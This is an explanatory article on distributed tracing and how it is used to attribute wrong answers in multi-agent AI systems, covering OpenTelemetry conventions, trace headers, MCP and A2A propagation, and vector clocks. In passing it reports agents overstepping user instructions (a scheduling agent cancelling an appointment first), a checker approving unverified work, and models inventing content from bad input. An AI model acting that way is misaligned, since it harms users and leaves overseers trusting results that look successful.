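# Distributed tracing and blame attribution for failures in multi-model AI systems

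## What is a trace, and why would an AI system need one?

Distributed tracing records how one request moves through a system of many separate programs. Each program logs what it did, when, and for which request, and other software later joins these logs into a single record called a trace. Engineers at internet companies developed the method in the 2000s to find the slow or broken parts of large web services. Developers now also use it on systems in which several AI models work on one task, because when the result is wrong, they need to find out which model, or which piece of code between the models, produced the error.

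### One request, many logs

Thousands of machines can help produce a single web page. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes what happens to a Google search. A front-end program sends the query to hundreds of servers, each of which searches its own piece of the index, while other systems pick advertisements, check the spelling and look for images and videos. An engineer who notices that searches have become slow cannot tell from the total time where the delay arises. The engineer may not know which services were involved, since teams add and change them from week to week. Other teams wrote most of them. A machine may also be slow only because an unrelated application is using it.

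A request that involves dozens of programs is heavier than usual. Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan (2023), in *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture*, counted 18,500 active services at Meta on one day in December 2022. Opening the notifications tab in one of Meta's apps set off a median of 498 service executions, but these came from a median of only 13 distinct services (39 at the 99th percentile). Requests to manage advertisements involved a median of two. The true numbers for these requests are somewhat higher because Meta's recording limits cut some traces short.

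Each program usually keeps its own log, and the logs are hard to match up. *X-Trace* (Fonseca, Porter and colleagues, 2007) uses Wikipedia as an example. In June 2006 it ran on 33 web caches, 4 load balancers, 105 web servers and 14 database servers. Suppose a user edits a page, reloads it and sees the old text. Some cache is returning a stale copy, and the administrators need to find out which one. Even if every machine keeps a log, they have no common way to tell which logs to open or which lines belong to that request. Repeating the request themselves may not help either, because theirs would probably take a different path.

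### Spans, trace IDs and parent IDs

Tracing gives each request a number at the start, and every program that handles the request copies that number into its records. The basic record, called a span, describes one timed operation. It contains the operation's name, start and end times, status, and attributes, which are labelled details such as the address a caller asked for. A trace is all the spans that belong to one request.

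Sigelman and colleagues illustrate the structure with five servers. Server A receives a user's request and calls B and C. B can answer at once, but C first needs work from D and E. In current practice, the tracing software on A generates a random trace ID and opens the first span, called the root span. When A calls C, it sends the trace ID and its own span's ID. C opens a new span, copies the trace ID, and stores A's span ID as its parent ID. C does the same when it calls D and E. Each machine saves its spans locally. A collector later gathers the spans that share a trace ID and uses their parent IDs to arrange them in a tree, so nobody has to know beforehand which servers will take part.

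Passing the two IDs along with a request is called context propagation, and OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* describes it as what makes distributed tracing possible. On the web, the IDs usually travel in a header, a line of metadata attached to the request. *Trace Context* (2021), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, defines the format: a version number, a trace ID of 32 hexadecimal characters, a parent ID of 16, and a set of flags, one of which indicates whether the caller may have recorded its own part. If any program along the way drops the header, the next program has no trace ID to copy, and its spans end up in a separate trace.

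A span's status field is important for understanding many failures in AI systems. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* lists three possible values. "Unset", the default, means the operation finished without an error. "Error" means an error occurred. "Ok" means a developer explicitly marked the span as successful, which is rarely necessary. Informally, "status OK" covers both Unset and Ok. Neither value implies that anyone checked the content of the answer, unless a developer wrote such a check.

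X-Trace, in 2007, carried one task ID through every layer of the network, from the web request down to individual data packets. Google's Dapper, described in 2010 after more than two years in use, showed that the idea worked at very large scale. Its designers put the tracing code into a few libraries that nearly all Google programs already shared, so most programmers did not have to think about it. Two open-source projects, OpenTracing and OpenCensus, then offered similar tools to everyone else. Sigelman and McLean, who came from the two rival projects, wrote in *A brief history of OpenTelemetry so far* (2019) that the biggest problem with either project was that there were two of them. The projects merged that year into OpenTelemetry, and W3C first recommended a shared header format in February 2020 so that tools from different vendors could continue one another's traces. OpenTelemetry is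 now the usual standard. CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026) reports more than 1.3 billion downloads of the project's Python package in twelve months. OpenTelemetry's contributors are also adding naming conventions for AI agents.

### Why Dapper could ignore most requests

Recording traces takes time and storage. On a Google web-search cluster, Sigelman and colleagues found that tracing every request raised the average response time by 16.3%. Tracing one request in 16 raised it by 2.1%, which was within the measurement error, and tracing one in 1,024 had no measurable effect. The first production version of Dapper therefore recorded only one request in 1,024. Keeping only some traces is called sampling.

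Google lost little by tracing only one request in 1,024, because its engineers were mostly looking for patterns. At 10,000 requests a second, that rate still gives about ten traces every second, and a fault that matters in such a service will occur thousands of times. Sigelman and colleagues acknowledged that services with less traffic might miss important events at that rate, but said that such services can handle the load of tracing every request.

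OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* describes two methods for choosing which traces to keep. Head sampling makes the choice at the start of a request, often by a calculation on the trace ID. Tail sampling applies rules after most of the spans have arrived, for example to keep every trace that contains an error or took unusually long.

Both methods are poorly suited to finding out why one particular AI report came out wrong. The investigator needs the trace of that report, and a sample of similar ones is a poor substitute. Head sampling at Dapper's rate would almost certainly have discarded it, and a tail rule that selects traces with errors or delays would miss a wrong answer that arrived promptly. Systems with low traffic can avoid this problem more easily, since OpenTelemetry suggests that a system producing tens of small traces per second or fewer may not need sampling.

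Dapper also limited what it recorded, which is harder to do when tracing AI systems. For privacy and security, it stored the names of the calls between programs but not the contents of the messages, unless a developer chose to add them. Its spans averaged 426 bytes. That is often enough for an engineer investigating a delay, but when an AI model has misread a request, the evidence is in the text of the messages.

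### What changes when the parts are AI models

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that surrounding code, called the scaffold, runs in a loop so that it can work through a task in several steps, call tools and send messages to other agents. The scaffold builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and passes on its messages. A tool call is a request that the model writes in a set format, such as for a web search or a database query. The scaffold carries it out and puts the result into the model's next prompt. The transcript is the full text of the run, including inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs. In a multi-model system, several model calls or agents, often from different providers, contribute to one result.

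Tracing extends fairly easily to multi-model AI systems, since a model call or a tool call is also an operation with a start and an end. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) examines runs that typically have tens to a few hundred spans, with 64 in a representative run of a database assistant. Separate kinds of span cover model calls, tool calls, memory and handoffs between agents.

AI agents differ from web services mainly in how they fail. A broken web service usually returns an error or runs slowly, and both show up in a span, but an agent can return a fluent wrong answer on time with status OK. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In one, a patient asks a scheduling agent to move an appointment but keep the old one until a new slot is confirmed. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then finds no free slot, yet every tool call returns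 a success code. In the other, an agent classifies a "sightseeing tour" as a conference activity and reimburses it, and the trace shows a normal path from receipt to payment.

Code between the models can do the same kind of damage. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes a case in which a proxy drops one of the user's messages, the model makes up an answer without it, and monitoring tools count the well-formed reply as a success. The damage may also appear late. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives the example of an outdated memory record that enters at step 3 and causes a visible failure only at step 18.

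In *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write database queries for 100 questions. When it wrote the queries directly, 84% ran without an error but only 20% gave the right result, so fewer than one in four of the queries that ran were right. A stronger model would presumably do better on the same questions, but the success status would still not show which answers to trust.

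Such failures can last a long time. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs. In one, an error page ended up in saved data, and a model that read it wrote an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened. The system sent the analysis to the user while every automated test passed. A person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the failures, after between 13 hours and 60 days. Wu selected only silent failures from a single system, so these figures don't show how common such failures are. Most of the 22 had ordinary causes, such as a skipped installation step or a suppressed error message, and only four involved a model turning bad input into a false story.

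Silent failures existed before AI systems. Cloud engineers have long known about "gray failures", in which a component degrades while its monitors show it as healthy, and Wikipedia's stale page would also have loaded without an error. Once engineers know about such a fault in a web service, they can often write a test for it, for instance by comparing the cached page with the database. Free-text answers to open questions are harder to test because there is rarely such a simple reference to compare them with.

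### An example: the missing year

Suppose a user asks a system of four agents how much a company's revenue grew in 2025. Revenue was 4.0 billion in 2024 and 4.4 billion in 2025, so the right answer is 10%. The coordinator (model A) asks for "the latest revenue" without specifying a year. The researcher (model B) finds the 2024 figure but labels it 2025. The analyst (model C) compares it with the 2024 figure and reports no growth. The checker (model D), whose instructions are to confirm the year of every figure, approves the report.

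All four spans share one trace ID. In simplified form they look like this:

| Span ID | Parent ID | Agent | Time (seconds) | Status | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Coordinator (model A) | 0.0–38.0 | Unset | User's question about 2025 | "Revenue did not grow" |
| 2 | 1 | Researcher (model B) | 1.5–14.0 | Unset | "Find the latest revenue" | 2025 revenue: 4.0 billion |
| 3 | 1 | Analyst (model C) | 14.5–22.0 | Unset | 2025: 4.0 billion; 2024: 4.0 billion | Growth: 0% |
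| 4 | 1 | Checker (model D) | 22.5–36.0 | Unset | Draft report; "confirm the year of every figure" | Approved |

A record in Dapper's default style would omit the last two columns, and the run would appear healthy. With those columns, an investigator can begin to work on three separate questions.

One question is what happened, and the table shows much of this. The coordinator didn't specify a year in its request, and the researcher attached the wrong year to the figure in its reply. But the table doesn't contain the true figure for 2025, so someone has to look that up elsewhere before they can tell from the trace that there was an error.

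A trace also can't establish what caused the wrong answer, because that requires a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. If the coordinator had written "revenue for 2025", the researcher might have found 4.4 billion. If the checker had looked up the year, it might have stopped the report. Either change could have been enough to prevent the error, but the trace records only the run that took place. Fonseca and colleagues acknowledged the same limit in 2007, writing that for many problems X-Trace would show the effect and not the cause, though it would identify the components involved so that engineers could examine them with other tools.

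Assigning blame also requires a standard for what each part should have done. The coordinator was vague, but that may be acceptable if a researcher is supposed to ask for clarification. The researcher made the first false statement. The analyst received identical figures for two different years and did not question them. The checker did not follow an explicit instruction. If blame goes to whoever made the earliest false statement, the researcher is at fault, but if it goes to whoever breached a clear instruction, the checker is. People who study failure attribution have to choose such a rule before they can name a decisive step. An investigator might also consider the person who wrote the coordinator's vague prompt or the companies that supplied models B and D, none of whom has a span in the trace.

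## How is an agent run recorded as spans, and how does its trace ID travel?

The table of the missing year has one row per agent, which is much less detailed than a real trace. Each agent called a model at least once, and the researcher also ran a search. Tracing software can record each of these operations as its own span. For the trace to be readable, programs from different vendors have to use the same names for the same things, and each program has to pass the trace ID to the next. OpenTelemetry publishes names for spans and their attributes in its semantic conventions. The trace ID travels separately, in a short line of text called `traceparent`.

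### A span for each operation

The model call is the smallest unit commonly recorded as a span. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the span's name combines the operation and the requested model, as in "chat gpt-4". Each span also has a kind. CLIENT marks the caller's side of a call to another program, SERVER marks the receiving side, and INTERNAL marks work inside a single process. Most model calls are CLIENT spans because the model runs on a provider's machines.

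An agent usually makes several model calls, and an `invoke_agent` span encloses them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a client form of this span for agents that run as remote services, such as those hosted on Amazon Bedrock, and an internal form for agents that run inside the calling program, such as those built with LangChain or CrewAI. The calling program can record everything beneath an internal agent's span, but for a remote agent it can record only its request and the reply. The steps in between appear in the trace only if the remote service records and shares them.

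An `invoke_workflow` span covers a run in which ordinary code determines which agents act and in what order. If a check never ran, the fault may lie in that code, whereas in a run led by a coordinating agent, a model may have skipped the check.

An `execute_tool` span covers a tool run, and a `retrieval` span covers a search through stored documents. Other spans describe messages in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data. One span covers the agent's request and another covers the tool server's work, both with names such as "tools/call get_weather". The monitoring company OpenObserve points out that an MCP server can report a failed tool in a field named `isError`, inside a response that is successful at the protocol level. Tracing code that checks only for protocol errors would miss the failure and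 leave the span's status unset.

### Which details are there by default

OpenTelemetry gives each attribute a requirement level. These are the attributes that matter most for working out which part of a system failed:

| Detail | Attribute | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's name, ID and version | `gen_ai.agent.name`, `.id`, `.version` | Required when available |
| Conversation | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Required when available |
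| Provider | `gen_ai.provider.name` | Required |
| Model requested | `gen_ai.request.model` | Required when available |
| Model that responded | `gen_ai.response.model` | Recommended |
| Token counts | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `.output_tokens` | Recommended |
| Messages to and from the model | `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | Opt-in |
| System instructions | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | Opt-in |
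| Descriptions of the available tools | `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | Opt-in |
| Tool arguments and results | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `.result` | Opt-in |

The requested model name and the one in the response can differ. A program may request "gpt-4" and receive an answer from "gpt-4-0613", a specific version, so the name in the response is better evidence of which model produced the text. The provider's name may be wrong, because many companies accept requests in OpenAI's format and a tracing library may label all of them "openai" even when the model comes from elsewhere. OpenTelemetry suggests using the model names and the server's address to identify the actual system.

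For remote agents, the newer version of OpenTelemetry's conventions lists the requested model but no longer the responding one. A remote agent may use several models on one task, so a single name would often mislead. But this means the names of the models that responded can be recorded only in the remote service's own spans, which the caller may never see.

A conversation ID links the traces of one conversation. If the user of the revenue system asks a follow-up question an hour later, that question starts a new trace. Honeycomb, a company that sells tracing software, requires the ID on every span of a conversation so that its tool can group them. Tracing libraries can fill in the ID only where the framework or provider keeps track of the conversation. Developers who manage the conversation history themselves have to add it.

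Token counts measure how much text went into and came out of the model, where a token is a word or part of a word. They don't record the text itself, but an unusually small input count can suggest that the scaffold left something out, as the proxy in *FailureAtlas* did when it dropped a user's message.

By default, the record contains names, sizes and times, but not the text of prompts and replies. An earlier version of the conventions, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, gave three reasons for letting users turn off capture of this text. People type private information into AI applications, the messages can be very large, and sending them all to a tracing system can slow it down. These are good reasons, but an operator who wants to investigate wrong answers has to turn on text capture before the failure happens.

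Even with full capture, the recorded input may differ from what the model read. The scaffold sends a list of messages, which the provider's software then formats into a single text, and some failures arise in that formatting. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same Llama model ignored tool results behind one gateway and used them behind another, because of how its template handled system messages. The scaffold's span would contain the tool result in both cases.

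### The missing year as a nested trace

Suppose the researcher in the revenue example is a separate service that finds figures through an MCP tool, while the other three agents run in one program. The coordinator's model plans the work at the start and writes the answer at the end. With OpenTelemetry's names, the trace looks roughly like this (times in seconds):

```
invoke_agent coordinator                INTERNAL    0.0–38.0
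  chat model-a                          CLIENT      0.2–1.4
  invoke_agent researcher               CLIENT      1.5–14.0
    POST /researcher                    SERVER      1.6–13.9
      invoke_agent researcher           INTERNAL    1.7–13.8
        chat model-b                    CLIENT      1.8–4.0
        execute_tool find_revenue       INTERNAL    4.1–9.0
          tools/call find_revenue       CLIENT      4.2–8.9
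            tools/call find_revenue     SERVER      4.4–8.8
              retrieval company_filings CLIENT      4.6–8.5
        chat model-b                    CLIENT      9.1–13.7
  invoke_agent analyst                  INTERNAL   14.5–22.0
    chat model-c                        CLIENT     14.6–21.9
  invoke_agent checker                  INTERNAL   22.5–36.0
    chat model-d                        CLIENT     22.6–35.9
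  chat model-a                          CLIENT     36.1–37.9
```

The trace now has sixteen spans. The checker's span has no tool call or retrieval spans beneath it, so the checker approved the report without looking anything up. It could have confirmed the year only if its prompt already contained the source document.

The opt-in text would add Model A's first output, which contains the vague request for "the latest revenue", and the tool's result. From that result, an investigator could tell whether the researcher put the wrong year on a correctly labelled figure or repeated a label that was already wrong in the database. Without it, the investigator could blame the researcher for someone else's data error.

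### Conventions still in development

OpenTelemetry has not finished these conventions. In 2026 the project moved them from its main collection to a separate repository, and the old address now shows only a *Moved* notice. In June the new repository's front page listed no releases and had "TODO" in place of the address for its machine-readable schema. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the software company TrueFoundry, Wang (2026) found the conventions still marked "Development" on 21 August, with no official release. Some websites, including Business Tech Navigator, have wrongly reported a stable release.

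Because the conventions are unfinished, attribute names still change. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` (Greptime, 2026). OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* says that existing tracing libraries should keep producing the older names by default, so that upgrades don't break dashboards. Users can switch to the newest version with a setting. One trace may therefore contain both old and new names, and a search on `gen_ai.provider.name` would miss spans that use the old one.

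### The `traceparent` header, field by field

The `traceparent` format, which joins the spans, is older and more settled than the names on them. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) gives the example `00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`, in which hyphens separate the four fields.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | `00` | Version of the format |
| Trace ID | `0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c` | The same for every span in the trace |
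| Parent ID | `00f067aa0ba902b7` | The caller's current span |
| Flags | `01` | The caller may have recorded its own span |

A program sends this value as a header with each HTTP request. In the revenue example, the coordinator's program sets the parent field to the ID of its `invoke_agent researcher` span. When the researcher's service calls the tool server, it sends the same trace ID, with the ID of its own `tools/call` span as the parent.

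Two optional headers can travel with the trace ID. `tracestate` holds data for particular tracing products, and `baggage` holds values that the application chooses. Kube Agentic Networking, a group that works on agents for Kubernetes, proposes using `baggage` to pass the ID of the user who delegated authority to an agent. Each later agent's record could then identify the user on whose behalf it acted.

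### MCP carries the context inside the message

HTTP headers can't carry the trace ID to every MCP server, because many run on the same machine as the agent and communicate with it through standard input and output. These plain text channels between local programs have no headers. The connection can't identify the trace either, since an MCP client may send unrelated requests over the same connection.

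MCP therefore puts the context into each message, in a field named `_meta` that holds extra information about the request. In the revenue example, the main part of the researcher's message to the tool server could look like this:

```json
"method": "tools/call",
"params": {
  "name": "find_revenue",
  "arguments": { "period": "latest" },
  "_meta": {
    "traceparent": "00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-5c1e9a47d2b803f6-01"
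  }
}
```

Several programs already did this before the Model Context Protocol (MCP) made it official. MCP normally asks for prefixes on such keys, but the proposal that made the practice official explains that traces would not join if one developer wrote `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent` and another wrote `traceparent`. The current specification, dated 28 July 2026, reserves `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` without a prefix.

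The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires tracing values to follow the W3C formats "when present", so a client can comply without ever sending a trace ID. By contrast, a server must reject any request that lacks the protocol version. Self-reported client and server names are also unverified, and the specification advises against relying on them for security decisions. Investigators should be similarly cautious about them.

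Support in MCP's own software packages varies. Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* guarantees that the Ruby package delivers the keys to the tool's code unchanged, but the package creates no spans, so the tool's author has to connect the values to a tracing system. *Add basic OpenTelemetry tracing for client and server requests* (Kludex, 2026) added client and server spans to the Python package in March, though the package records nothing until a user sets up OpenTelemetry. According to the agent framework Strands Agents, version 2 of the Python package passes the trace context along automatically, but the framework has to patch the package's private code for version 1.

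### Between agents under A2A

Agents often call one another through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in April 2025. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a machine-readable description of its skills and how to reach it, and other agents send it tasks. Version 1.0 of the A2A specification leaves tracing to "established enterprise practices". Its principle of opaque execution lets agents work together without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tools.

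Developers carry the trace ID in different ways. AG2's *Tracing Remote Agents* describes an agent framework that sends it in the HTTP header. The tracing company Openlayer uses the same header and notes that ordinary HTTP tracing libraries add it automatically. Splunk's tracing package instead puts the trace context, including the ID, in the A2A message's metadata. Either method works when both sides use it, but an agent that checks only the headers will not find an ID in the message metadata.

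Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an optional traceability extension to the protocol that works in the opposite direction, with the called agent returning a list of its steps along with its answer. Each step is a call to a tool or another agent, and if that other agent also supports the extension, its list nests inside the first. The caller can then learn what happened inside an outside agent without access to that company's tracing system, but it has to trust the outside agent's account. Another extension, by Aion, sends the W3C headers forward only and advises against returning trace data in the reply, because it assumes that both sides report to a shared tracing system.

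### Where the chain breaks

Traces often break at tool servers. Langfuse, another maker of tracing software, notes that MCP clients and servers produce separate traces unless the developer passes the context between them. In the revenue example, the researcher's `execute_tool` span would still record that the tool took 4.9 seconds, but the retrieval beneath it would be in another trace with no shared ID. An investigator would then have trouble finding which document supplied the figure.

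Programs that pass requests between agents can lose the trace ID even when both ends handle it correctly. syn-zhu (2026), in *fix*, a proposed change to the open-source agent platform kagent, reported that the platform's controller dropped HTTP headers, including `traceparent`, when it forwarded requests to agents. The proposed change routes requests around the controller. It also sets up the agents' software to read the header, so restoring the header alone would not have been enough.

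If the coordinator places a job in a queue and a worker picks it up ten minutes later, the HTTP request that created the job has already ended, so the worker can't read `traceparent` from the request's header. The sender has to store the value in the queued message, and the worker has to read it before opening its first span. Otherwise, the worker's spans start a new trace.

The trace ID can also be lost when an agent starts a subagent as a separate process, as coding tools often do, because the new process, like a local MCP server, may have no HTTP connection to its parent. Cole's *Meta Field Propagation Conventions* applies MCP's solution to the Agent Client Protocol, which connects programs such as code editors to coding agents, by putting the trace ID in the same `_meta` field. A developer who starts the subagent with a plain command has to pass the ID another way, such as in an environment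 variable.

Calls to another company's agent are the hardest case because the caller can't fix a gap in the trace alone. The agent may receive a correct header and use the trace ID in its own spans, but the other company may not share those spans. Each company then has only its own half of the trace, even though both halves share an ID.

A trace can also break within one company's system. Siddharth and colleagues at IBM built six agents that together turn engineers' requests into queries and charts about computer systems. The agents reach one another through A2A and their tools through MCP. Five of them record their model and tool calls with software based on OpenTelemetry, but each writes to its own log, so following one request means joining the logs of every agent it reached. Siddharth and colleagues note that passing the trace context over A2A "would make this direct". They tested each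 agent separately, so their results don't show how well the joined logs would explain a failure that crossed several agents.

One defect they found involved reading a model's output, a step for which OpenTelemetry's AI conventions have no operation. The prompt for their chart-drawing agent included an instruction not to wrap the output in a code block, but the program that read the output required one. Current models followed the prompt, so the pipeline as built would have produced no charts. The model-call span would contain a correct answer because the failure happened afterwards, in the scaffold. A developer who wants the reading step in the trace has to create a custom span for it.

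### Recording both ends of a message

An `invoke_agent` span covers a whole call, from the request to the reply. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that records messages in more detail. It creates an `a2a_send` span when an agent sends a message and an `a2a_receive` span when the recipient gets it. The sender puts the trace context into the message, and the receiver uses it to connect the two spans. The span names refer to messages between agents in general, so the system need not use the A2A protocol.

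Both spans contain the sender, the recipient, a message ID, a short preview and a hash. A hash is a fixed-length code calculated from the text, and any change to the text almost certainly changes the code. An investigator can therefore check whether a message arrived intact without storing the full text. If the two hashes match in the revenue example, the coordinator's request was already missing the year when it was sent. A send span with no receive span would suggest the message was lost.

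The tool can also cause faults deliberately by delaying, dropping or shortening a message, making a tool call time out, or returning a malformed model reply. The affected operation keeps its usual span, with added attributes that name the fault, so a user can compare a normal run and a faulty run span by span. The user has to do this by hand because the tool does not rank possible causes.

Seyedghorban and colleagues tested only delays. They ran 30 programming tasks five times under each of three conditions: no fault, a one-second pause at the first model call in the planning phase, and a one-second pause before the planner's message to the coder. In a small two-agent demonstration, the model-call pause added an average of 1.05 seconds to the run, and the message pause 1.30 seconds. But in ChatDev, a system whose agents design, write and test software, the model-call pause added an average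 of 48.1 seconds (median 13.9), and the message pause 59.2 seconds (median 6.6).

Seyedghorban and colleagues may be overstating the ChatDev figures when they describe a small delay cascading through many later steps. The message pause looks worse than the model-call pause by average but better by median, so a few very long runs probably account for much of the effect. Some of the extra time may also come from ordinary variation, since ChatDev's models can reply differently on each run. A pause doesn't change the text a model reads unless it causes something else to time out, so dropping or shortening messages, which the tool already supports, would be a closer test of wrong answers like the missing year.

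## Why does a tree of spans not show what caused what?

In the revenue example, the wrong figure went from the researcher to the analyst, but no link in the trace joins their spans. Both spans are children of the coordinator's span, because the coordinator called both agents. A parent link records which operation started which, and a span has at most one parent, as Packt's *Correlating spans with links* explains. That works well for a chain of calls, but an agent's output usually draws on many texts besides the request that started it, and the parent link doesn't record those.

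### Influence outside the tree

Errors can spread unseen through shared memory. *Towards an Agent Operating System* calls the delay between a stale memory record and the failure it causes "temporal displacement". Suppose one agent saves "latest revenue: 4.0 billion" at step 3, the company then publishes a newer figure, and another agent reads the old one at step 18 and puts it in a report. The write and the read are separate tool spans under different agents. An investigator who follows parent links from the failed span to the root never reaches step 3. If the first agent saved the record in an earlier conversation, the write isn't even in the same trace. Standard spans also don't show how fresh a memory record was.

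Two agents can also damage each other's work without exchanging a message. For example, a coding agent and a testing agent might both open the same configuration file. If each changes a different line and saves the whole file, the last save erases the other agent's change. Both tool calls succeed, so the trace contains two sibling spans without errors. Some conflicts are even harder to detect because they depend on what the data means. If one agent stores "forecast: increasing" and another stores "forecast: decreasing", an ordinary database accepts both.

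Merged prompts cause a different problem. A coordinator may send its model a prompt built from forty earlier messages, but the model-call span has only one parent, the coordinator's own agent span. If the answer is wrong, any of the forty messages could be the source of the error, and the tree doesn't help identify which one.

### Happened-before

Computer scientists worked on a version of this problem long before AI agents. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, wanted to order events on separate computers whose clocks never quite agree. He defined a relation, "happened before", that doesn't use clock times at all. It has three rules:

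- If one process does *a* and later does *b*, then *a* happened before *b*.
- If *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt, then *a* happened before *b*.
- If *a* happened before *b*, and *b* happened before *c*, then *a* happened before *c*.

A process here is anything that does one thing at a time, such as a simple agent. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. They may be an hour apart by the clock, as long as no chain of messages leads from one to the other.

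Lamport also showed how to number events so that the numbers respect this order. In a slightly stricter version of his method, each process keeps a counter, adds one at each event and attaches the result to every message it sends. When it receives a message, it takes the larger of its own counter and the message's number, and adds one. If *a* happened before *b*, then *a* always has the smaller number. The reverse doesn't hold, because two agents that never communicate both count upwards, so an event in one will often have a smaller number than an unrelated event in the other.

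Vector clocks remove this ambiguity. They are usually credited to Colin Fidge and Friedemann Mattern, who worked independently in the late 1980s (*Who invented vector clocks?*, 2023). Each process keeps a list of counters, one for every process in the system. It adds one to its own entry at each event and sends the whole list with each message. The receiver adds one to its own entry and then, for every entry, keeps the larger of its own value and the received value. Schwarz and Mattern prove in *Detecting Causal Relationships in Distributed Computations* that *a* happened before *b* exactly when no entry in *a*'s list is larger than the matching entry in *b*'s, and the lists differ. If each list has an entry larger than the other's, the events were concurrent.

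### Two agents and a shared note

Suppose agents A and B share a note about a company's revenue. Writing the note counts as sending a message and reading it counts as receiving one, so the note has to carry the clock values from its last write. A writes the wrong figure, B reads it, and A then corrects it. B, still working from the old text, adds a growth rate and saves the whole note, overwriting A's correction.

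| Time (seconds) | Event | Lamport clock | Vector clock [A, B] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A writes "2025 revenue: 4.0 billion" | 1 | [1, 0] |
| 1 | B finishes a search of its own | 1 | [0, 1] |
| 2 | B reads the note | 2 | [1, 2] |
| 5 | A corrects the figure to 4.4 billion | 2 | [2, 0] |
| 7 | B saves the old figure with "growth: 0%" | 3 | [1, 3] |

The vector clocks show that B had not read A's correction when it saved the note. A's entry is larger in [2, 0], the correction, and B's is larger in [1, 3], the save, so the two events were concurrent. B's clock counts only one of A's events, and the correction was the second. The timestamps alone make it seem that B ignored a correction that was already two seconds old, and the Lamport clocks, 2 and 3, are consistent with that. An investigator might now look at the program that stored the note, because it let B overwrite a version B had never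 read. A's original mistake, at [1, 0], happened before B's save and could have influenced it.

The lists grow with the number of processes, which Schwarz and Mattern call the method's major drawback. But in a system of a dozen agents, a dozen numbers per message is tiny compared with the prompts. Investigators can also calculate the vectors afterwards by working backwards through a log that matches every send with its receipt. The message spans that llmmas-otel records would provide these matches for messages between agents, but not for information passed through shared notes and files.

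That gap could mislead an investigator, because the proof assumes processes communicate only by messages. If the note carried no clock values, B's save would have the vector [0, 3] and would look concurrent with A's mistake at [1, 0]. The investigator would then conclude that B's error was independent of A's, even though B had copied A's figure.

Even with complete records, "happened before" means only that, in Lamport's words, "it is possible for event a to causally affect event b". When agents take turns, this rules out very little. In the revenue example, every earlier operation happened before the final answer in this sense, and so did all forty messages in the merged prompt. Vector clocks are most useful for ruling agents out when several work at once.

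### Recording where each text came from

Developers can shorten the list of candidates by recording the sources of each prompt. They can do this with span links, which Datadog's *Span links* describes as connections between causally related spans that are not parent and child, whether in the same trace or in different ones. Google Cloud gives the example of a program that handles a batch of requests from several traces. A merged prompt has much the same structure, so its model-call span could link to each of the forty spans that produced a message. For memory, the scaffold can save the writer's trace ID and span ID with the record, so that an agent reading it a week later can link back to the write. Developers generally have to add these links themselves, because an ordinary tracing library can't determine where the pieces of a prompt came from.

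A span may produce several texts, so it also helps to give each message, document and memory record its own ID and hash. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) describes a recording tool that can store a text under its hash and refer to it from the event log. But when an agent paraphrases or summarises a document, the new text has a different hash, and the connection to the original is lost unless the scaffold records it at that moment.

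Memory also needs version numbers. If the store keeps old versions and logs which one each read returned, an investigator can trace the read at step 18 to the write at step 3. Otherwise, the investigator has to infer which write replaced which. A version number can't show that the world has changed since the write, so a useful record would also include when an agent last checked the fact.

A provenance graph joins all of this together. Its nodes are texts and operations, and each edge has a type. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, define nine types of edge in four groups:

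| Edge types | What they record | How to establish them | Revenue example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use, Generate, Update | Which operation read, produced or replaced a text | Mostly from the log | The analyst's model call read "2025: 4.0 billion" |
| Derive | That one text is a transformation of another | By comparing the texts | "Growth: 0%" is a calculation from the two revenue figures |
| Trigger, Depend-on | That a step would have gone differently without something earlier | Usually by re-running the task with a change | Given 4.4 billion, the analyst would have reported 10% |
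| Support, Contradict, Invalidate | Whether one text backs, conflicts with or cancels another | By reading both texts | The 2025 filing contradicts the researcher's figure |

The survey deliberately has no edge for "came earlier", because timestamps already give the order and an edge would suggest a dependence that nobody has established. Each edge also has an origin: the running system logged it, a person or model inferred it later, or the agent declared it, for example by citing a source. Wang and colleagues treat declared edges as the weakest. They also class any claim that an agent or step was responsible for a failure as inferred, and a report on the failure should label it that way.

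### Rebuilding the graph from ordinary logs

Most logs don't contain these edges, so some tools try to reconstruct them. *AgentTrails* (2026) looks for operations whose output a later operation used, first by matching identifiers and values, then with a language model for the ambiguous cases. It keeps exact matches distinguishable from the model's suggestions. Nobody yet knows how accurate such graphs are because, as the paper acknowledges, the field lacks benchmarks with known dependencies.

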